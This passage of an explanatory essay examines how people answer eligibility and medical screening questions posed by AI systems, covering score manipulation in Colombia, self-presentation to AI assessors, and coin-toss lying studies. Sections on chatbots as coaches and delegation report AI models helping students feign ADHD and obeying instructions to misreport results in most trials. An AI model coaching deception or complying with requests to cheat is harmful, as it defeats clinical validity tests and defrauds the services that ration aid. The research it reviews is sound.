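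Some advice makes answers more accurate. A caseworker might explain that a question about hospital stays includes psychiatric wards, or that hiding a drug problem out of shame will lower a client's priority. In both cases, the more accurate answers would raise the client's score, so an operator who sees scores rise can't tell from the scores alone whether applicants have become more candid or better at exaggerating.

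### The jump in Colombia's poverty scores

Some of the clearest evidence of what can happen when people learn an eligibility formula comes from Colombia, although there mainly officials used this knowledge. Between 1994 and 2003, municipalities carried out a door-to-door Census of the Poor, part of a system called SISBEN. A formula turned each family's answers about housing, utilities, education, income and family members into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance, and after 2002 the scores were also used to help decide who got other benefits, such as food for elderly people.

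Camacho and Conover analysed the records of about 18 million people in urban areas. Poverty does not change sharply at the threshold score of 47, so about as many families should score just below it as just above it. Until 1998, the difference was not distinguishable from zero. Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, clearly more families scored just below the threshold than just above it, and the gap widened over the following years.

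Before local politicians had the formula, they used the census in another way. Many residents believed that an interview was enough to qualify them, and the number of interviews rose sharply before mayoral elections. In the 2011 version of their study, Camacho and Conover call the timing of the interviews strategic and the later changes to scores corrupt.

#### Ruling out real changes in poverty

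The jump could have had innocent causes. Camacho and Conover tested the main ones.

| Innocent explanation | How they tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The formula naturally produces more scores just below 47 | They worked out the scores for about 16 billion possible combinations of answers | No jump at 47 |
| People became poorer, for example in the 1999 recession | They applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which gave people no reason to lie | No jump in any of the surveys |
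| Poorer municipalities held their interviews later | They tracked the poverty rates of the municipalities that were interviewing | No significant change |
| Officials got better at finding poor neighbourhoods | They counted interviews in richer and poorer neighbourhoods of the same municipality | Roughly steady, apart from peaks before elections and a slight rise in the very poorest areas after 2000 |

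The household surveys are the most persuasive of these tests. They covered similar people and used the same formula, so a real fall in living standards would have appeared in them too. A recession might lower many families' scores, but it would not explain why the effect stops at exactly 47.

#### Who changed the answers

Camacho and Conover also recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. The recalculated scores mostly matched the official ones and showed the same jump, so in most places people manipulated the answers rather than the final score. This test can't distinguish a family that lied to the interviewer from a clerk who altered the form afterwards, because both leave a false answer and a correctly calculated score.

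Copied answers are better evidence against officials. One municipality recorded interviews on a single day with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods, who all had a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Nationwide, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% fell below the threshold, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 household survey.

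The jump was also larger where mayoral elections were more closely contested, as one would expect if politicians were trading eligibility for votes. This link appeared in the six months before an election, but not in the six months before that or in the same months a year earlier.

Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had altered scores, equal to about a third of those who should have qualified. They don't rule out that applicants lied, and they mention stories of families who hid possessions or borrowed children for the interview. They also cite Bottia and colleagues, who documented manipulation by individuals in the second version of the census.

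An operator that scores applicants could check its records for a jump in the number of scores at the eligibility threshold, like the one in Colombia. A refill chatbot that asks yes-or-no questions about symptoms has no score or threshold, so patients could learn which answers it accepts without producing such a jump.

### Guessing what an AI assessor wants

Colombia's officials had the formula in a pamphlet, but people who have no information about a rule still adjust their answers to what they imagine it to be. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) ran 12 studies, mostly about job or college applications, with 13,342 participants in total. They predicted that people would present themselves to an AI as more analytical and less intuitive because they assume that an AI values analysis.

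The table lists four of the studies. The effect size *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The last study used a different measure, *r*, on which 0.1 is small.

| Participants | Measure | Human assessor | AI assessor | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 278 freelancers applying for a real job | Self-rating from 1 (intuitive) to 7 (analytical) | 4.02 | 4.41 | *d* = 0.25 |
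| 513 people imagining a college application | Agreement with analytical statements, from 1 to 7 | 5.59 | 6.00 | *d* = 0.44 |
| 1,138 people describing how they approach tasks | Agreement with analytical statements, from 1 to 7 | 5.60 | 5.85 | *d* = 0.26 |
| 1,789 people competing for places in a research pool | Sum of the ranks they gave to four analytical traits out of eight (10 is the most analytical, 26 the least) | 18 | 16 | *r* = 0.11 |

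The freelancers had a real job to gain, but Goergen and colleagues could not guarantee random assignment on the hiring platform. Participants in the research pool study were randomly assigned and had something at stake, and the effect was small.

In the third study, some participants described themselves without expecting to be assessed. They averaged 5.42, so people shaded their answers for a human assessor and shaded them more for an AI. The same people later answered again, many of them for the other kind of assessor. If an employer had accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would have passed with an AI assessor but not with a human one. This figure leaves out anyone who would have passed only with the human, so it isn't a net change.

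Two further experiments tested whether beliefs about AI caused the shift. In one, Goergen and colleagues asked some participants to consider that they might be wrong about what the algorithm was good at. These participants then ranked their analytical traits about as low as people facing a human did. In the other, participants had to write down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, and they then presented themselves as even less analytical than people facing a human. An algorithm assessed both groups, so their beliefs about it must have changed their behaviour.

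Telling participants that an AI would handle the early stages and a human would make the final decision reduced the effect without removing it. The Utah pilots also combine software with human review, so patients there might still adjust their answers to suit the software.

These studies did not involve medicine or benefits, and someone who stresses their analytical side is not necessarily lying. The studies also don't show how beliefs about AI would change what people report about their symptoms. A patient who thinks the software just counts symptoms might leave out context that a clinician would want, while another might assume it can detect lies and answer more carefully.

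### Chatbots as coaches

People without a knowledgeable friend or a lawyer can ask a general-purpose chatbot for advice. Fuermaier and Niesten (2025), in *ChatGPT Helps Students Feign ADHD*, tested whether ChatGPT's advice helps people deceive an examiner. They collected questions from 22 students, put them to ChatGPT and condensed the replies into an information sheet. They then randomly assigned 110 university students to three groups and gave them all a clinical assessment for ADHD. Of these students, 42 served as controls, 35 feigned the disorder after reading about its symptoms, and 33 feigned it with the help of the ChatGPT sheet.

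The assessment detected fewer of the students who had the ChatGPT sheet than of those who had only read about the symptoms. The sheet had a small to medium effect on how the students presented themselves.

The comparison with the second group is useful because symptom descriptions have long been easy to find and may not help much. *The effects of symptom information coaching on the feigning of adult ADHD* reports an experiment from before chatbots, in which students who received such descriptions did not feign significantly more successfully than students who received nothing. Validity tests caught the feigned cases moderately well.

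Fuermaier and Niesten did not test a sheet written by a human expert, which might have worked just as well. The students also received a finished sheet that researchers had prepared through extensive questioning. Someone preparing alone might ask worse questions or believe a wrong answer, but could also ask follow-up questions about their own case.

Other studies examined the chatbots' replies rather than how successfully people used them. *A Pilot Analysis Investigating the Use of AI in Malingering*, a 2025 article in a forensic psychiatry journal, found that ChatGPT 3.5 could offer some guidance on feigning psychosis, with significant limits. In *Does generative artificial intelligence pose a risk to performance validity test security?*, researchers judged some chatbot replies to be a moderate or high threat to the secrecy of validity tests. The chatbots objected to requests for help with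 feigning, more strongly in 2024 than before. These chatbots are far less capable than those available in December 2026, so their mistakes and refusals are a poor guide to what someone would get today.

An applicant might instead let an AI model choose the answers. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared real patients' questionnaires with those completed by models playing psychiatric patients. Depending on the comparison, a classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly or only slightly better than chance. The models changed their answers only a little when warned that the questionnaire contained checks for exaggeration. The study did not include people coached by a chatbot, who might answer quite differently from a model playing a patient.

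### Letting a machine do the reporting

An applicant who hands a form to an AI agent may not need to learn which answers are accepted. Telling the agent to get the request approved might be enough. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested how people behave when they can have a machine do the reporting.

In the first experiment, 597 participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, up to 60 cents in total. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others used one of three methods to instruct a simple program to report for them.

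| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule stating what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose an honest or dishonest set of examples to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which participants could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results among those who did. People were most willing to cheat when they did not have to state the lie explicitly. This lowers m, the discomfort of lying, in the inequality, because a person who turns a dial towards profit never states a false number. The 15% may make people look less honest than they were, since any setting short of full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating.

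Köbis and colleagues then had people write instructions in ordinary language, as they would to a chatbot. Participants said that about 25% of the instructions asked for some dishonesty. In the die-rolling game, people asked for about as much cheating from a machine as from a human assistant. In a second game, about declaring income for tax, they asked for slightly more from the machine.

The larger difference was in how often the assistant obeyed. When told to cheat fully, human assistants complied roughly 25 to 40% of the time, even though they lost money by refusing. The AI models complied about 95% of the time in the die-rolling game and 60% in the tax game. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating the most. General reminders about honesty reduced it much less for most models.

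The sums were tiny and the models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old. Newer models may refuse more often. A patient also can't delegate a symptom report as completely as a die roll, because the agent has to learn the symptoms from the patient. But an applicant could describe their circumstances honestly to an agent and ask it to fill in the form "so that it goes through", without ever deciding which facts to leave out. Of the participants who tried both ways, 74% said they would rather do the task themselves in future, so many people may not want this kind of help.

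### Whether to publish the rule

The case for secrecy is that people can't easily tailor their answers to a rule they don't know. Fuermaier and Niesten draw this lesson from their experiment and advise clinicians to be careful about sharing test materials, sample questions and scoring methods. The case for openness is that people need to know a rule to challenge it, and that secrecy gives an advantage to anyone who gets advice from an insider.

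An invented example shows what each side is worried about. Of 1,000 people who apply to a housing programme, 400 meet its criteria. Under a hidden rule, 50 of the 400 are rejected because they describe their need in the wrong terms, and they can't find out why. Another 100 people who don't meet the criteria are approved because a caseworker told them what to say. The programme approves 450 people, 78% of whom qualify. If it publishes the rule, it approves all 400 who qualify but also 300 who don't, so only 57% of the 700 people approved qualify.

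If the programme has a home for everyone it approves, openness gives homes to 50 more people who qualify and 200 more who don't. If it has only 450 homes and draws lots among those it approves, about 257 homes go to people who qualify under openness, compared with 350 under secrecy. Openness is therefore harder to defend when there isn't enough for everyone approved. Keeping the rule secret still treats people unequally, because applicants who don't qualify get a home only if they know the right caseworker.

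In Colombia, the jump appeared soon after the government released the formula to the officials who controlled the records. These officials were well placed to misuse it, so the case supports secrecy less than it first seems to. Camacho and Conover found slightly smaller jumps in municipalities with more community organisations or higher newspaper circulation. This only weakly supports the idea that an informed public restrains insiders, because these places may have differed in other ways.

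Secrecy also does not stop people from acting on guesses, and secret rules can leak, as Hardt and colleagues warned in their work on strategic classification. In the Harvard Business Review article *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) recommend that employers practise "radical transparency" about what their AI evaluates. Their experiments suggest that this would not simply restore honest answers. When participants considered that an algorithm might value intuition, they presented themselves as more intuitive than they did to a human. Disclosure may therefore help people who would have guessed wrong to tailor their answers more accurately.

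Part of the disagreement can be resolved by specifying what would become public. A validity test must stay secret because it stops working when people recognise it, but an eligibility limit can be published if the system can verify the answer. For example, a customer who must step on a scale during a video call gains little from knowing the BMI limit for a weight-loss drug. Secrecy offers the most protection when the system has to rely on what the person reports. Some designers try to avoid choosing between secrecy and publication by using formulas that resist manipulation even when published, or audits that applicants can't predict.

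The hardest conflict is over whether to explain individual refusals. Suppose a family misses a benefit by one point because a clerk recorded a washing machine it doesn't own. The family can't correct the error unless someone tells it that the washing machine made the difference, but it can then tell its neighbours to hide theirs. Home visits would settle the family's appeal and catch any neighbour who hid a machine.

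## Whether people are franker with a machine than with a person

An applicant who knows which answer will get them access still has to give it, either to a person or to software. Software could reduce both the embarrassment of telling the truth (e in the inequality), which would make people more honest, and the discomfort of lying (m), which would make them less honest.

Experiments so far suggest that people are more willing to admit embarrassing things to a machine than to a person when nothing depends on the answer, but also more willing to lie to a machine when they gain by lying. The evidence is mixed on both points. It comes from surveys, research interviews, games for small sums and imagined situations, and none of it comes from an AI system that actually controlled access to medicine, benefits or services.

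### Embarrassing answers without an interviewer

Long before medical chatbots existed, survey researchers noticed that people disclosed more when no interviewer was involved. *It's Only a Computer*, by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, reviews studies in which people who filled in a questionnaire by themselves reported more abortions, more alcohol and drug use, and more sexual partners than people who answered an interviewer. It also cites a 1996 meta-analysis by Weisband and Kiesler, which found that people disclosed more personal information to computers than through other methods. The difference was especially large for behaviour that was illegal, unethical or stigmatised.

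Greist and colleagues tried a computer interview about suicidal thoughts as early as 1973. According to Gratch and colleagues, people gave it more honest answers and liked it better than the usual methods.

Studies in this area usually treat people as more honest when they report more stigmatised behaviour, on the assumption that few would invent an abortion or a drug habit for a survey. That assumption is weaker when such answers can help someone qualify for a service. An applicant for supportive housing has a reason to report a drug problem, so if applicants report more drug use on a screen than to a caseworker, the cause could be candour, exaggeration or both.

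In the 1990s, Weisband and Kiesler thought that computers gave people "an illusion of privacy" and the impression that their answers disappeared into the machine. People who now assume that software stores everything may feel they have less privacy with a computer than with a doctor.

### An interviewer that people believed was automated

A form differs from an interview in wording and pace, as well as in having no interviewer. Gratch and colleagues isolated one difference, the belief that somebody is listening. They recruited 239 adults through the advertising site Craigslist, and each talked with the same animated woman on a screen, who asked about matters such as sleep, nodded, and offered sympathy. This was an early AI interviewer, software that asks questions in text or speech and chooses follow-up questions based on the answers.

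The researchers told some participants that software ran the character and others that a person in another room was controlling it and could see and hear them. They separately varied who really ran it, so some participants who thought they were alone with software had a hidden human operator.

Participants who believed the character was automated scored 16.5 on a scale of fear of being judged, compared with 18.6 for those who believed a person controlled it. They also described themselves less flatteringly on a questionnaire designed to detect attempts to make a good impression (56.3 compared with 59.8). Whether a person or a computer actually ran the character made no difference to either score. One participant who believed that people were listening in said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

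The effects are modest. The article reports a difference in fear of judgement of 0.75 standard deviations, but its own averages and standard errors imply about half that. The researchers also dropped more than a third of the participants, including everyone who gave the wrong answer when asked who had controlled the character. People who doubt what researchers tell them may differ from those who don't, so dropping them could have biased the comparison.

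These scores measure how people felt and described themselves, not what they disclosed. USC Today reported that, in a journal version of the experiment, people were more open about their symptoms when they believed no human was observing. The researchers did not check the reported symptoms against any medical record.

In Utah, a physician may read a patient's answers, but only after the chat has ended, which might inhibit people less than a live listener would. Gratch and colleagues describe drug surveys by Turner and colleagues in which an interviewer asked questions aloud and respondents wrote their answers on a separate sheet and sealed it in an envelope. People answered more honestly this way, although they knew somebody would eventually open the envelope.

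Any benefit may also fade with use. Gratch and colleagues cite work by Vardoulakis in which people gave socially desirable answers more often as they kept talking to a virtual character, but less often as they kept using a text-based system. Patients may need a refill every 30 to 90 days, so how frankly they answer a chatbot the first time may not predict how frankly they answer it the fifth time.

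### Soldiers and a virtual interviewer with no link to their records

Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, used a similar virtual interviewer with people who had a career to protect. Their first study covered 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had returned from a year in Afghanistan. They answered three questions about symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder on the official post-deployment form. Within two days before or after that, they answered the same questions on an anonymous computer form and then discussed the symptoms with the interviewer. Because of technical failures, only 24 sets of answers were complete.

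| How the 24 soldiers answered | Average number of symptoms, out of three | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Official form | 0.25 | 6 |
| Anonymous form | 0.33 | 8 |
| Virtual interviewer | 0.79 | 19 |

The soldiers reported significantly more symptoms to the interviewer than on either form. Their answers on the two forms did not differ significantly, although Warner's much larger comparison of soldiers in Iraq had found a wide gap between named and anonymous answers.

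This study did not test how frank soldiers are with a machine when their answers to it could affect their careers. Only the official form could do that. The recordings of the interviews stayed with the research team, and the soldiers knew this. For a proper test, Lucas and colleagues would have had to tell the soldiers that the military would receive what they said to the virtual interviewer.

The comparison with the anonymous form is fairer, because neither set of answers had consequences. But the form asked for a "yes" or "no" about nightmares and unwanted thoughts following a terrible experience, while the interviewer invited soldiers to talk about any bad dreams, or any memories that kept going through their heads. An open question with a lower threshold could draw out more symptoms whether a person or a machine asked it.

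A second study used the same wording for a virtual interviewer and an anonymous form. Its 126 participants, all current or former service members, reported an average of 1.21 symptoms to the interviewer and 1.05 on the form, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The researchers then split the group by scores on an earlier symptom checklist. People with low scores reported an average of 0.53 symptoms to the interviewer and 0.17 on the form, a clear difference. People with high scores reported about the same number in each format.

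Lucas and colleagues suggest that a virtual interviewer could detect people whom questionnaires miss. That may be right, but people who have reported almost nothing on paper have little room to report less, so an error in a second measurement is more likely to raise their score than to lower it. Everyone also filled in the anonymous form first, and it may have reminded some people of symptoms that they then mentioned in the interview.

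### Patients who would rather tell a doctor

In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) expected people to open up to a chatbot but found no sign that they did. They asked 373 adults to imagine a mental health consultation and gave them all the same conversation to read, which ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Some participants imagined talking to a doctor in person. Others saw the conversation as a phone chat with either a doctor or a chatbot. All participants then rated how willing they would be to disclose private information and how unconstrained they felt.

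| Imagined listener | Participants | Willingness to disclose | Feeling unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor in person | 98 | 4.78 | 4.76 |
| Doctor by computer | 141 | 4.23 | 4.52 |
| Chatbot | 134 | 3.85 | 4.44 |

Participants were significantly less willing to confide in the chatbot than in the doctor they met in person. They were also less willing to confide in the doctor by computer than in person, so part of the gap comes from using a computer. The difference between the chatbot and the doctor by computer could be due to chance, so the results don't show that people withhold more from an AI than from a human they can only type to. No two groups differed significantly in how unconstrained participants felt.

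The comparison between the two phone chats has another weakness. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that they had chatted with a machine. The chatbot group averaged 5.92, and the group that chatted with a doctor averaged 5.12. Many in the doctor group seem to have mistaken the doctor for a bot or thought the question was about the phone.

Alsaad and colleagues think that doubts about trust, privacy and authenticity outweighed any relief at not being judged. In the inequality, worries about privacy belong under R, the other losses from disclosure. A person might feel no shame in front of a chatbot and still not want its operator to have a record that they hear voices. Unwillingness to confide also differs from lying. Nobody in this experiment had to choose between the truth and a denial, whereas a patient who dislikes a refill chatbot can't skip its question about suicidal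 thoughts and still get the refill.

People may also say more when they think of the listener as human. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which people wrote longer replies to a chatbot that researchers had introduced as a person called Sam. Participants found Sam more comforting too, although most suspected that both agents they talked to were chatbots.

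The human's role may explain why this seems to contradict the experiment with the animated interviewer, in which people were more at ease when they thought no human was involved. The human in that experiment was a stranger watching from another room, whereas Sam took part in the conversation. People may like talking to a human but dislike being watched by one. A refill chatbot that sends answers to an unseen physician is closer to being watched.

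### Coin tosses reported for money

In all of these studies, people gained nothing by hiding a symptom from the machine. In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) tested the opposite case, in which lying earned people money and the truth was not embarrassing. They asked 468 people, recruited through two Swiss universities, to toss a coin ten times at home, where nobody else could see it, and report the results. Each successful toss earned 2 Swiss francs, up to 20 francs (about $20) in total.

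The researchers randomly assigned people to report by calling a person, chatting by text with a person, calling a recording, or filling in an online form. As in the die-rolling games, they could estimate how much each group lied, but not how much each individual did. Honest people succeed on half their tosses on average. If people misreport a share k of their losing tosses, the success rate they report is p = 0.5 + 0.5k, so k = 2p − 1. A group that reports 60% successes has misreported about 20% of its losing tosses.

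| How people reported | Successes reported | Losing tosses misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call to a person | About 54% | 7.6% |
| Text chat with a person | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| Voice call to a recording | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| Online form | About 62% | 23.4% |

People cheated less only when a person received their report. The difference between the call and the chat could be due to chance, as could the difference between the recording and the form. The recording used the experimenters' own voices, so a human voice alone did not keep people honest.

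*Cohn* (2022), a summary for businesses from the University of Michigan School of Information, reports that 9% of participants cheated when talking to a person and 22% when reporting to a bot. But those figures match the percentages of tosses that were misreported when the two human groups and the two machine groups are pooled. The percentage of people who cheated at least once could be quite different.

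Anonymity does not explain the result, because the experimenters knew every participant's name, email address and Skype name, whichever way they reported. Patients who use the Utah pilots have also proved their identity, but this experiment suggests that identifying them would not make up for the absence of a person. Fear of awkward questions is also an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had promised not to ask any.

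#### Believable and unbelievable lies

If everyone reported their coin tosses honestly, 5.5% would be expected to claim eight or more successes. In fact, 8.4% of those reporting to a person claimed that many, compared with 20.9% of those reporting to a machine. Claims of six or seven successes were also more common than chance would produce, but about equally common in both groups. Participants were apparently about as willing to tell a small, believable lie to a person as to a machine, but more willing to tell an implausible one to a machine.

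Maréchal and colleagues take this as a sign that people worry about how they look to a human listener. In a follow-up survey, 156 people imagined reporting to a person and to the recording, and said they would care much less about making a good impression on the experimenter when reporting to the recording.

Falsely denying a rare symptom doesn't look suspicious. If a human listener mainly discourages lies that look suspicious, replacing a clinician with a chatbot may increase false denials by less than the coin-toss results suggest. Replacing a person with a machine could matter more for forms that reward extreme claims, such as a benefit application that asks how many days a month a person is unable to work.

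#### Earlier experiments that found no difference

Maréchal and colleagues mention two earlier experiments, by Abeler and colleagues in 2014 and by Conrads and Lotz in 2015, that found no significant difference in honesty between telephone and computer. They object that people in these experiments spoke to a human in one condition and typed to a machine in the other, so two things changed at once. That is a fair criticism of the design, but it doesn't explain why the experiments found no difference, because Maréchal and colleagues' own comparison of the voice call with the online form changed the same two things and found a large one.

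In an experiment by Hoffman and colleagues (not the aviation researchers), a humanlike robot that watched people reduced cheating about as much as a human observer did. So the presence of a machine does not always free people to lie. A robot that seems to monitor people may affect them differently from a recording that only takes down their answers.

#### Who chooses the machine

In a second experiment, 380 new participants tossed coins and reported the results on a form. They then chose whether to report another ten tosses on a form or by calling the experimenter, and about half chose each. People were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra success they had claimed in the first round. By that estimate, roughly 46% of people who claimed five successes would choose the form, compared with 65% of people who claimed ten.

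Maréchal and colleagues suggest that a company could let customers choose between a person and a form, then audit those who choose the form. But that choice is a weak sign of dishonesty even in a coin game, where nearly half of the people with ordinary results also preferred the form. It would be weaker still where the questions are embarrassing. One participant in the animated-interviewer experiment said the interviewer was "way better than talking to a person". A clinic that audited everyone who felt this way would put ashamed patients under suspicion as well as dishonest ones.

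### A chatbot may differ from a form

Biener and Waeber (2024), in *Would I lie to you?*, also paid people according to a private random draw and had them report the result to a chatbot or a human. They varied how much the listener showed signs of agency, roughly the ability to act and respond on its own account. These signs made people more honest with humans but not with chatbots. In an earlier working paper, Biener and Waeber found that people were least honest with a chatbot that could not show agency and most honest with a human who could.

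This agrees with the coin-toss experiment. But Biener and Waeber also found that people were as honest on a standard online form as in a chat with a human, while people in the coin-toss experiment misreported about twice as many losing tosses on the form as in the chat.

Nobody has resolved this conflict. One possible explanation is that people treat a form as an official declaration and a chat as casual talk, and the two forms differed in how official they seemed. The coin tosses also took place in 2013 and 2014, and the machine was a recording that could only prompt people for their results.

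If Biener and Waeber are right, a service that replaces its online form with a chatbot could get less honest answers, even though no human has left the process. If forms and talking machines reduce honesty equally, as the coin-toss studies suggest, the change would make little difference. The studies of embarrassment suggest that a friendly chatbot might instead persuade some people to report symptoms they would have left off the form.

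### Customers who deal with an AI agent

Marketing researchers have studied whether customers are more willing to cheat an AI agent than a human employee, mostly by describing a situation and asking people what they would do. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt*, found across four studies that people were more inclined to behave unethically towards AI and robots because they expected to feel less guilty. Giving the machine humanlike features reduced the effect. The recorded voice in the coin experiment made no such difference, perhaps because a voice that only reads out prompts still seems like a machine.

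In *No one is watching* (2026), Espartel, Rohden and Araújo gave 94 people a story about a traveller whose lost luggage was worth £500. The airline would pay up to £1,500 without proof. On average, participants guessed that the traveller would claim £726 from a human employee and £807 from an AI agent.

In the next study, 128 people imagined that an online shop had mistakenly given them a discount £200 larger than intended. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who had dealt with an AI agent rated their intention to keep the money at 5.41, compared with 4.74 for those who had dealt with an employee. The AI group also felt less judged, which statistically accounted for the difference.

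Keeping quiet about a refund error is more like some kinds of concealment from an AI system that controls access than misreporting a coin toss is, because the customer never has to say anything untrue. Similarly, a patient requesting a refill can fail to mention a new diagnosis that the chatbot didn't ask about.

A further study with 241 people varied whether the shop would find out. Again, those who dealt with the AI had stronger intentions to keep the money, though the size of the difference is unclear because the published averages and standard deviations are impossible on the seven-point scale the article describes. Espartel and colleagues also report that feeling less judged mattered most when detection was unlikely and the person did not see being moral as central to who they were. When detection was likely or being moral was central to the person's identity, dealing with an AI made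 less difference. The finding about detection is the most useful for a designer, because a service can make some lies easier to detect even though it can't choose its users' characters.

The evidence is weaker than three results in the same direction might suggest, because each difference between human and AI only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042, 0.048 and 0.034) and nobody in these studies could gain money by cheating. The researchers also tried to restore the missing restraint by asking people to write about a time they had worried about someone's judgement, but this did not make them feel more judged by an AI. If that holds elsewhere, starting a chatbot's questions with a general reminder that honesty matters to other people may have little effect.

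Kim and colleagues point to guilt as the explanation, while Espartel and colleagues point to judgement. The two are hard to separate because a person who feels judged is also likely to expect to feel guilty. The difference would matter if a company tried to make its chatbot seem disapproving. That might work on people who care what the listener thinks of them, but it would have less effect on people whose guilt depends on whether a human loses out.

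### Why a machine could make people both franker and less honest

Most of these results make sense if the main effect of using a machine is to remove the feeling of being judged. That would make it easier for people to admit that they drink too much, but also easier for them to lie.

Suppose software removes 80% of the embarrassment and half of the discomfort of lying. The table applies these invented figures to a health survey's question about heavy drinking and a refill gate's question about a side effect. Neither answer leads to any other loss, so R is zero.

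| | Drinking, in a survey | Side effect, at a refill gate |
|---|---|---|
| Access gained by concealing | 0 | 30 |
| Embarrassment avoided (e) | 30 with a person, 6 with software | 5 with a person, 1 with software |
| Risk of getting caught and expected harm (pS + H) | 0 | 18 |
| Discomfort of lying (m) | 20 with a person, 10 with software | 20 with a person, 10 with software |
| Result with a person | 30 against 20: conceals | 35 against 38: tells the truth |
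| Result with software | 6 against 10: tells the truth | 31 against 28: conceals |

The same software makes a drinker more honest and a patient seeking a refill less honest. Software reduces both the embarrassment of telling the truth and the discomfort of lying, and people become more honest if the embarrassment falls by more. The value of access is the same whether a person or software asks, so it doesn't determine which effect is larger. It still matters because it gives people a reason to lie about facts that aren't embarrassing, and software has little embarrassment to remove in those cases.

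Suppose people find it easier to admit embarrassing things to software than to a person, and also easier to lie to it. These effects conflict when patients are asked about suicidal thoughts before a prescription refill, because a true answer is embarrassing and also likely to delay the drug. The explanation therefore can't predict whether patients will be franker with a chatbot than with a clinician. For a housing questionnaire that gives points for drug use, it predicts higher scores with software, because applicants would find it easier both to admit a real drug problem and to invent one.

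In marketing experiments, people were more likely to lie to an AI agent than to a human for material gain, but less likely to lie to it to make themselves look good. A company might therefore decide to use humans for insurance claims and AI for health interviews. A refill chatbot combines the two situations, because its health interview determines whether the patient gets the medicine.

Fear of judgement explains several findings less well. People who imagined consulting a chatbot did not feel any freer than people who imagined consulting a doctor. People were as honest on Biener and Waeber's online form, which can't judge anyone, as they were with a human in a chat. People also told a chatbot more when researchers introduced it as human. Judgement is probably one of several things that change when software replaces a person. A patient may also trust the software less, worry more about who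 keeps the record, or think the software can check answers against other data, which would raise p, the chance of getting caught.

It is also unclear how much either effect weakens when a human reads the answers later, as in the first phase of the Utah pilots, but both may largely persist. The sealed-envelope results suggest that people stay franker about embarrassing things. The coin-toss results suggest that they also stay more willing to lie for money, because participants knew that a human experimenter was running the study and would pay them.

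### An experiment that would vary embarrassment and stakes together

None of the experiments above varied both how embarrassing a true answer was and how much the person would lose by giving it. To vary embarrassment, researchers could have some participants report their score on a quiz that they believe most children can pass, and that they mark themselves in private, while others report a number they drew. Half of each group would receive a fixed payment, and half would earn more for reporting a higher score or number. Within each of these four groups, half would report to a person in a text chat and half to a chatbot that used the same words.

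The researchers would not need to know anyone's true result. Random assignment would make the true scores about the same in every group, so a difference between the averages that people reported to the person and to the chatbot would show which listener heard more false answers. If machines mainly remove judgement, the results should look like this:

| | Fixed payment | Higher payment for a higher report |
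|---|---|---|
| Neutral number | Little lying to either | More lying to the chatbot |
| Embarrassing quiz score | Less lying to the chatbot | Could go either way |

Only the bottom right cell resembles a refill gate. It is also the only cell for which the explanation makes no prediction, so we would need the experiment to find out what happens there.

Such an experiment would need about 700 people in each of its eight groups, or 5,600 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that payment had changed the chatbot's effect by 10 percentage points. This assumes that about a third of the people in each group would claim a high score. The two coin-toss experiments had 848 participants between them.

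Such a study would still use money in place of medicine. A refill service could run a more realistic version by randomly assigning patients to a chatbot or a nurse, with both asking the same question about missed doses. Both groups would be told that their answer could delay the refill. Missing doses is mildly embarrassing, and pharmacy records would give a rough independent sign of it, because patients who skip pills tend to collect their refills late.

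## Asking in ways that make an honest answer safer

A service that screens requests with AI can change both its questions and what happens to people who give worrying answers. In the disclosure inequality, better questions mainly reduce embarrassment (e) or make lying more uncomfortable (m). Better consequences raise the chance of access after an honest answer (a_h) or reduce the other losses from disclosure (R).

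Gentle wording has a limited effect when the consequences of answering "yes" are serious. The patient in the earlier example had 85 points in favour of concealing her suicidal thoughts and 45 against. A question that removed all her embarrassment would only lower the 85 to 75, so she would still conceal them.

### Wording and order

A patient who skips a pill most weekends could answer "yes" to "Are you taking your medicine as prescribed?" without feeling dishonest. With a question about a specific behaviour, such as "On how many of the past seven days did you miss a dose?", the same patient has to count the days or knowingly give a false number. The drawback is that a narrow question can miss other lapses, such as stopping the drug for two weeks last month.

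A concrete question can still set a low threshold, for example by asking about any bad dreams. Such wording may be much of the reason soldiers in the first study by Lucas and colleagues reported more symptoms to the virtual interviewer than on the anonymous form. The gap was much smaller in the second study, which used the same wording in the interview and on the form, though the two studies involved different people. A lower threshold also flags more people who don't need a clinician.

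Another approach is to present the behaviour as common, for example by starting with "Many people miss a dose now and then." This should reduce e. It may also raise m, because a patient who claims never to miss a dose looks less believable, and people in the laboratory lied less when a lie looked more suspicious. Celhay and colleagues found that people hid their benefits less where more of those around them received benefits. This offers some indirect support, but it concerns how common receiving benefits actually was, not how a question described it. Where a programme rewards people for having problems, such wording could make an invented problem easier to claim.

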